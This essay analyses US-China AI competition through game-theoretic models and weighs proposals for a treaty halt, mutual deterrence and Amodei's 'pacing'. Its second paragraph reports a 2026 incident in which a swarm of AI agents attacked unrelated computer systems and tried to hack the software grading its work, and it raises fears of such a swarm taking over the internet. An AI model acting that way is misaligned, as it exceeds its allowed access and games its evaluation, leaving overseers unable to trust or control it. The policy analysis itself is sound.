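Power-transition theory and the Thucydides trap both treat power as something one side gains and the other loses. But advanced AI could also harm both sides. If a company in either country lost control of a very capable system, or terrorists used one to design a biological weapon, the damage might cross borders. The most ambitious proposals for limits concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task.

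*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the software that graded its work. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, says it has had similar but milder incidents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

### A race that could hurt both sides

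Suppose two governments can each either limit AI development or race. If both limit it, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each government does better by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), although both would prefer to limit AI together than to race.

The example can also include a catastrophe that would lower each side's payoff by 10, with a probability of 15 percent if one side races and 20 percent if both do. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, limiting alone is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and racing together is worth 2 − 2 = 0.

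| A government's choice | No shared danger, other limits | No shared danger, other races | Shared danger, other limits | Shared danger, other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

With the shared danger, a government does better to limit if the other limits and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is mutual racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together.

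The outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If the loss is less than about 6.7, both sides race. If it is more than 20, both limit. In between, either outcome is stable. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three regions in a more detailed model, where two firms adjust their speed over time and the risk grows as their AI gets further ahead of safety research. They think the model may also apply to the United States and China.

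In one version of restraint, the leading firm eventually pauses, while the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. If the two governments behaved this way, the United States would lose its lead.

The calculation also depends on whether a second racer makes a catastrophe much more likely. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) compares games in which the two sides' risks add up with games in which they do not. If the risks add up fully in the example above, the probability of catastrophe is 30 percent when both sides race. A race between both is then worth −1, so a government should limit even if its rival races. If the second racer adds no risk, a race between both is worth 0.5, and joining a race becomes more attractive.

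A large enough prize can bring back the prisoners' dilemma. If racing alone were worth 6 instead of 4 before accounting for the catastrophe, it would be worth 4.5 afterwards, and both sides would race again. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner takes nearly everything, a greater shared danger doesn't deter the racers. James Fearon doubts that AI could ever guarantee a disarming first strike. If he is right, the prize is smaller, which is a reason for some optimism about restraint.

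### Trust and belief in the danger

Let t be the probability that the other side will limit. Limiting is worth 3t − 0.5(1 − t) and racing is worth 2.5t, so a government should limit only if t is above one half. If the loss from the catastrophe were 15 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to one sixth, so the two sides need less trust in each other when the danger is greater.

Promises do little to create this trust. A government that secretly plans to race gets 2.5 if its rival limits and 0 if its rival races, so it has a reason to promise restraint and talk about safety. An honest government would say the same things, so a rival's sincere warnings about AI can sound like an attempt to slow the leader down.

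Both governments also have to believe in the danger. Suppose Beijing thinks a catastrophe is only half as likely as Washington does. By Beijing's own estimate, racing alone is then worth 3.25, more than the 3 from mutual restraint, and racing together is worth 1, more than the 0.25 from limiting alone. Beijing therefore races whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, it races too, however frightened it is. The result is the same if Washington is the sceptic. Smith (2026) accordingly argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that both the sceptics and China need to be "properly scared".

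Distrust between governments and doubt about the danger both lead to a race, so an outside observer can't easily tell them apart. Inspections could reassure two governments that both fear a catastrophe but distrust each other, whereas a government that doubts the danger needs evidence of it.

The game above treats the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap in capability to a similar game, also with a 15 percent risk from racing. It finds that racing is most tempting near parity, when a small sprint could decide who wins. Power-transition theory also treats parity as dangerous, but for a different reason. In some of the paper's cases, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

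Experimental evidence also suggests that the greater danger comes from the side that is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player race in which each player could expect 59 points if both always chose safety, or 68 points, before accounting for the chance of disaster, if neither ever did. Never choosing safety therefore gave a higher expected score if the chance of disaster was below 13 percent. However, each player risked a disaster that would affect only themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when one player can ruin both.

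China's AI models are only months behind American ones. If models matter more than hardware, the two countries are close to the conditions in which Roussel and colleagues expect a race.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that could last for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because the computing needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year.

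Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and almost two years to reach the banned level. Members would also deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join.

The draft therefore combines a cap on training with joint denial, but it doesn't cap the number of chips a country owns. Companies could keep running existing models, which would leave the United States with a large advantage in using AI. But both countries would face the same cap on training, and Scher and colleagues admit that this would cede the American technological lead. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computing as the draft would allow.

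The treaty would require large sacrifices, so the case for it depends on how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents evidently thought the chance was lower. In the example above, mutual restraint is stable only if one side racing alone carries a risk of catastrophe above 10 percent, because the catastrophe is counted as a loss of just 10. If the loss were 100, a risk above 1 percent would be enough. People who fear extinction can therefore support a halt even if they think extinction is unlikely, while those who expect only accidents that companies could repair have little reason to support one.

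A second objection is that each country would give the other some control over its AI development. Either country's inspectors could refuse to approve a monitored training run, and the American and Chinese members of the treaty's governing council would each have a veto. These powers would protect both countries from being outvoted, but either could also use a safety objection to block a run that would mainly benefit the other. Neither could lift the ban alone, even if convinced that the danger had passed.

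Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger. This is plausible if the main obstacle is that leaders doubt the danger, but two well-informed governments in a stag hunt may still race because they distrust each other.

### Deterrence, and denial to everyone else

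In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the abilities it would ban, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of secret work. They also reject an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, because China would notice it and try to stop it.

Their alternative has three parts. The first is deterrence through "mutual assured AI malfunction", the threat to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance or projects that might slip out of control. The attacks could range from covert interference to, in an extreme case, bombing data centres. The second is to keep advanced chips and dangerous models from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. The third is competition, which includes making more AI chips in the United States in case of a conflict over Taiwan.

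This strategy does not cap either power's chips. For hardware, it relies on shipment records, inventories and location features to track where the chips are. Washington and Beijing would both benefit from keeping chips from terrorists, just as the superpowers both benefited from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

Deterrence could work even if neither government believed in a shared catastrophe. In the first version of the game, racing alone had a payoff of 4. If sabotage would cut that to 1, mutual restraint would be the better choice whenever the chance of successful sabotage was above one in three.

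But this assumes that each side can tell which projects are worth sabotaging, and that the victim won't strike back. Amodei says that AI is starting to help build its successors across the industry, so a rival might see almost any leading company as a target. Hendrycks and colleagues want the two powers to agree on escalation steps and allow inspections, so that neither sabotages an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They argue against a moratorium on the grounds that such cooperation is lacking, but their own strategy needs some of it too.

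Jointly denying chips to terrorists also leaves a gap, because anyone can download the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. If one of those models could help build a weapon, denying chips would be much less useful. To close that gap, Beijing would have to restrict models that are helping Chinese companies win users abroad.

### Slowing down without giving up the lead

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposes "pacing", which means slowing AI's improvement, but not halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Independent evaluators would first get employee-like access to the leading companies. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, provided they could verify compliance.

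Amodei would let American companies slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects, if they took the lead, could "militarily dominate democracies" and would take the risks that American companies were avoiding. He therefore also wants Washington to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, had already called access to such chips and equipment the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

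The argument for a secure lead is that if the United States is a year ahead, its companies can spend that year on safety without falling behind. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average since 2023. If American companies used up a seven-month lead, they would be at parity, where Roussel and colleagues find racing most tempting. Chip controls might lengthen the lead, but they also make Chinese cooperation less likely.

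A central disagreement is therefore how much time safety requires. A US lead might be nearly enough if safety takes a year, but if it takes decades, as Scher and colleagues think possible, no plausible lead would be long enough. A halt would then have to include China and eventually everyone else.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. This makes the argument less persuasive in Beijing, even if it is right.

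Bauschard's more serious objection is that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. This is the usual logic of preventive action, except that here the rising power fears its position will worsen. He also points out that Amodei expects AI to obey governments when he discusses China, but elsewhere in the same essay fears losing control of it.

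Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that any slowdown would help Beijing. This is a strong objection to an open-ended American pause but a weaker one to a slowdown shorter than the American lead, although nobody can measure that lead precisely enough to be sure when to speed up again.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants a mutual deal, and thinks Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get one. Such a threat could sway Beijing even if it were sceptical of the danger. In the example where Beijing thinks the catastrophe only half as likely, it gains just 0.25 by racing alone, so a penalty slightly larger than that would make it prefer mutual restraint, provided it expected Washington to keep its side. But because China controls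 rare earths, such a threat would hurt the United States too.

### Do Washington and Beijing see the danger alike?

Officials and scientists in China have acknowledged catastrophic risks from AI for years. In November 2023 China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in calling for red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared disorderly competition over AI to a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

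The scientists' statement is the best evidence of sincere concern, because its red lines would also restrict Chinese research. The officials' statements are harder to interpret, because a country that is behind gains if the leading country slows down.

The response to Amodei's essay showed how quickly suspicion can divert discussion from risk. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". One Chinese commentator, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while trying to restrict its chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These objections concern Amodei's motives and terms, so they don't show whether Beijing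 would accept a slowdown on equal terms.

Ten days later in Washington, Xi Jinping called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control", while Donald Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. Trump's officials see a Chinese lead as itself a grave danger, a view for which Amodei cites Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. So although both governments talk about risk, Washington puts more weight on losing the race and Beijing on American dominance.

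American public opinion could narrow the difference. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But many of them may be worried about jobs or electricity, and a government that shares those worries has much less reason to seek a deal with China than one that fears a catastrophe.

The two governments' later agreements, on an incident channel and on human involvement in military decisions, suggest that they share some fears. But the agreements are weak evidence of a shared view of superintelligence, because a government that thought a catastrophe very unlikely could sign them too. Pausing a large training run and letting the other side verify the pause would be better evidence, since a government that doubted the danger would have little reason to do this.
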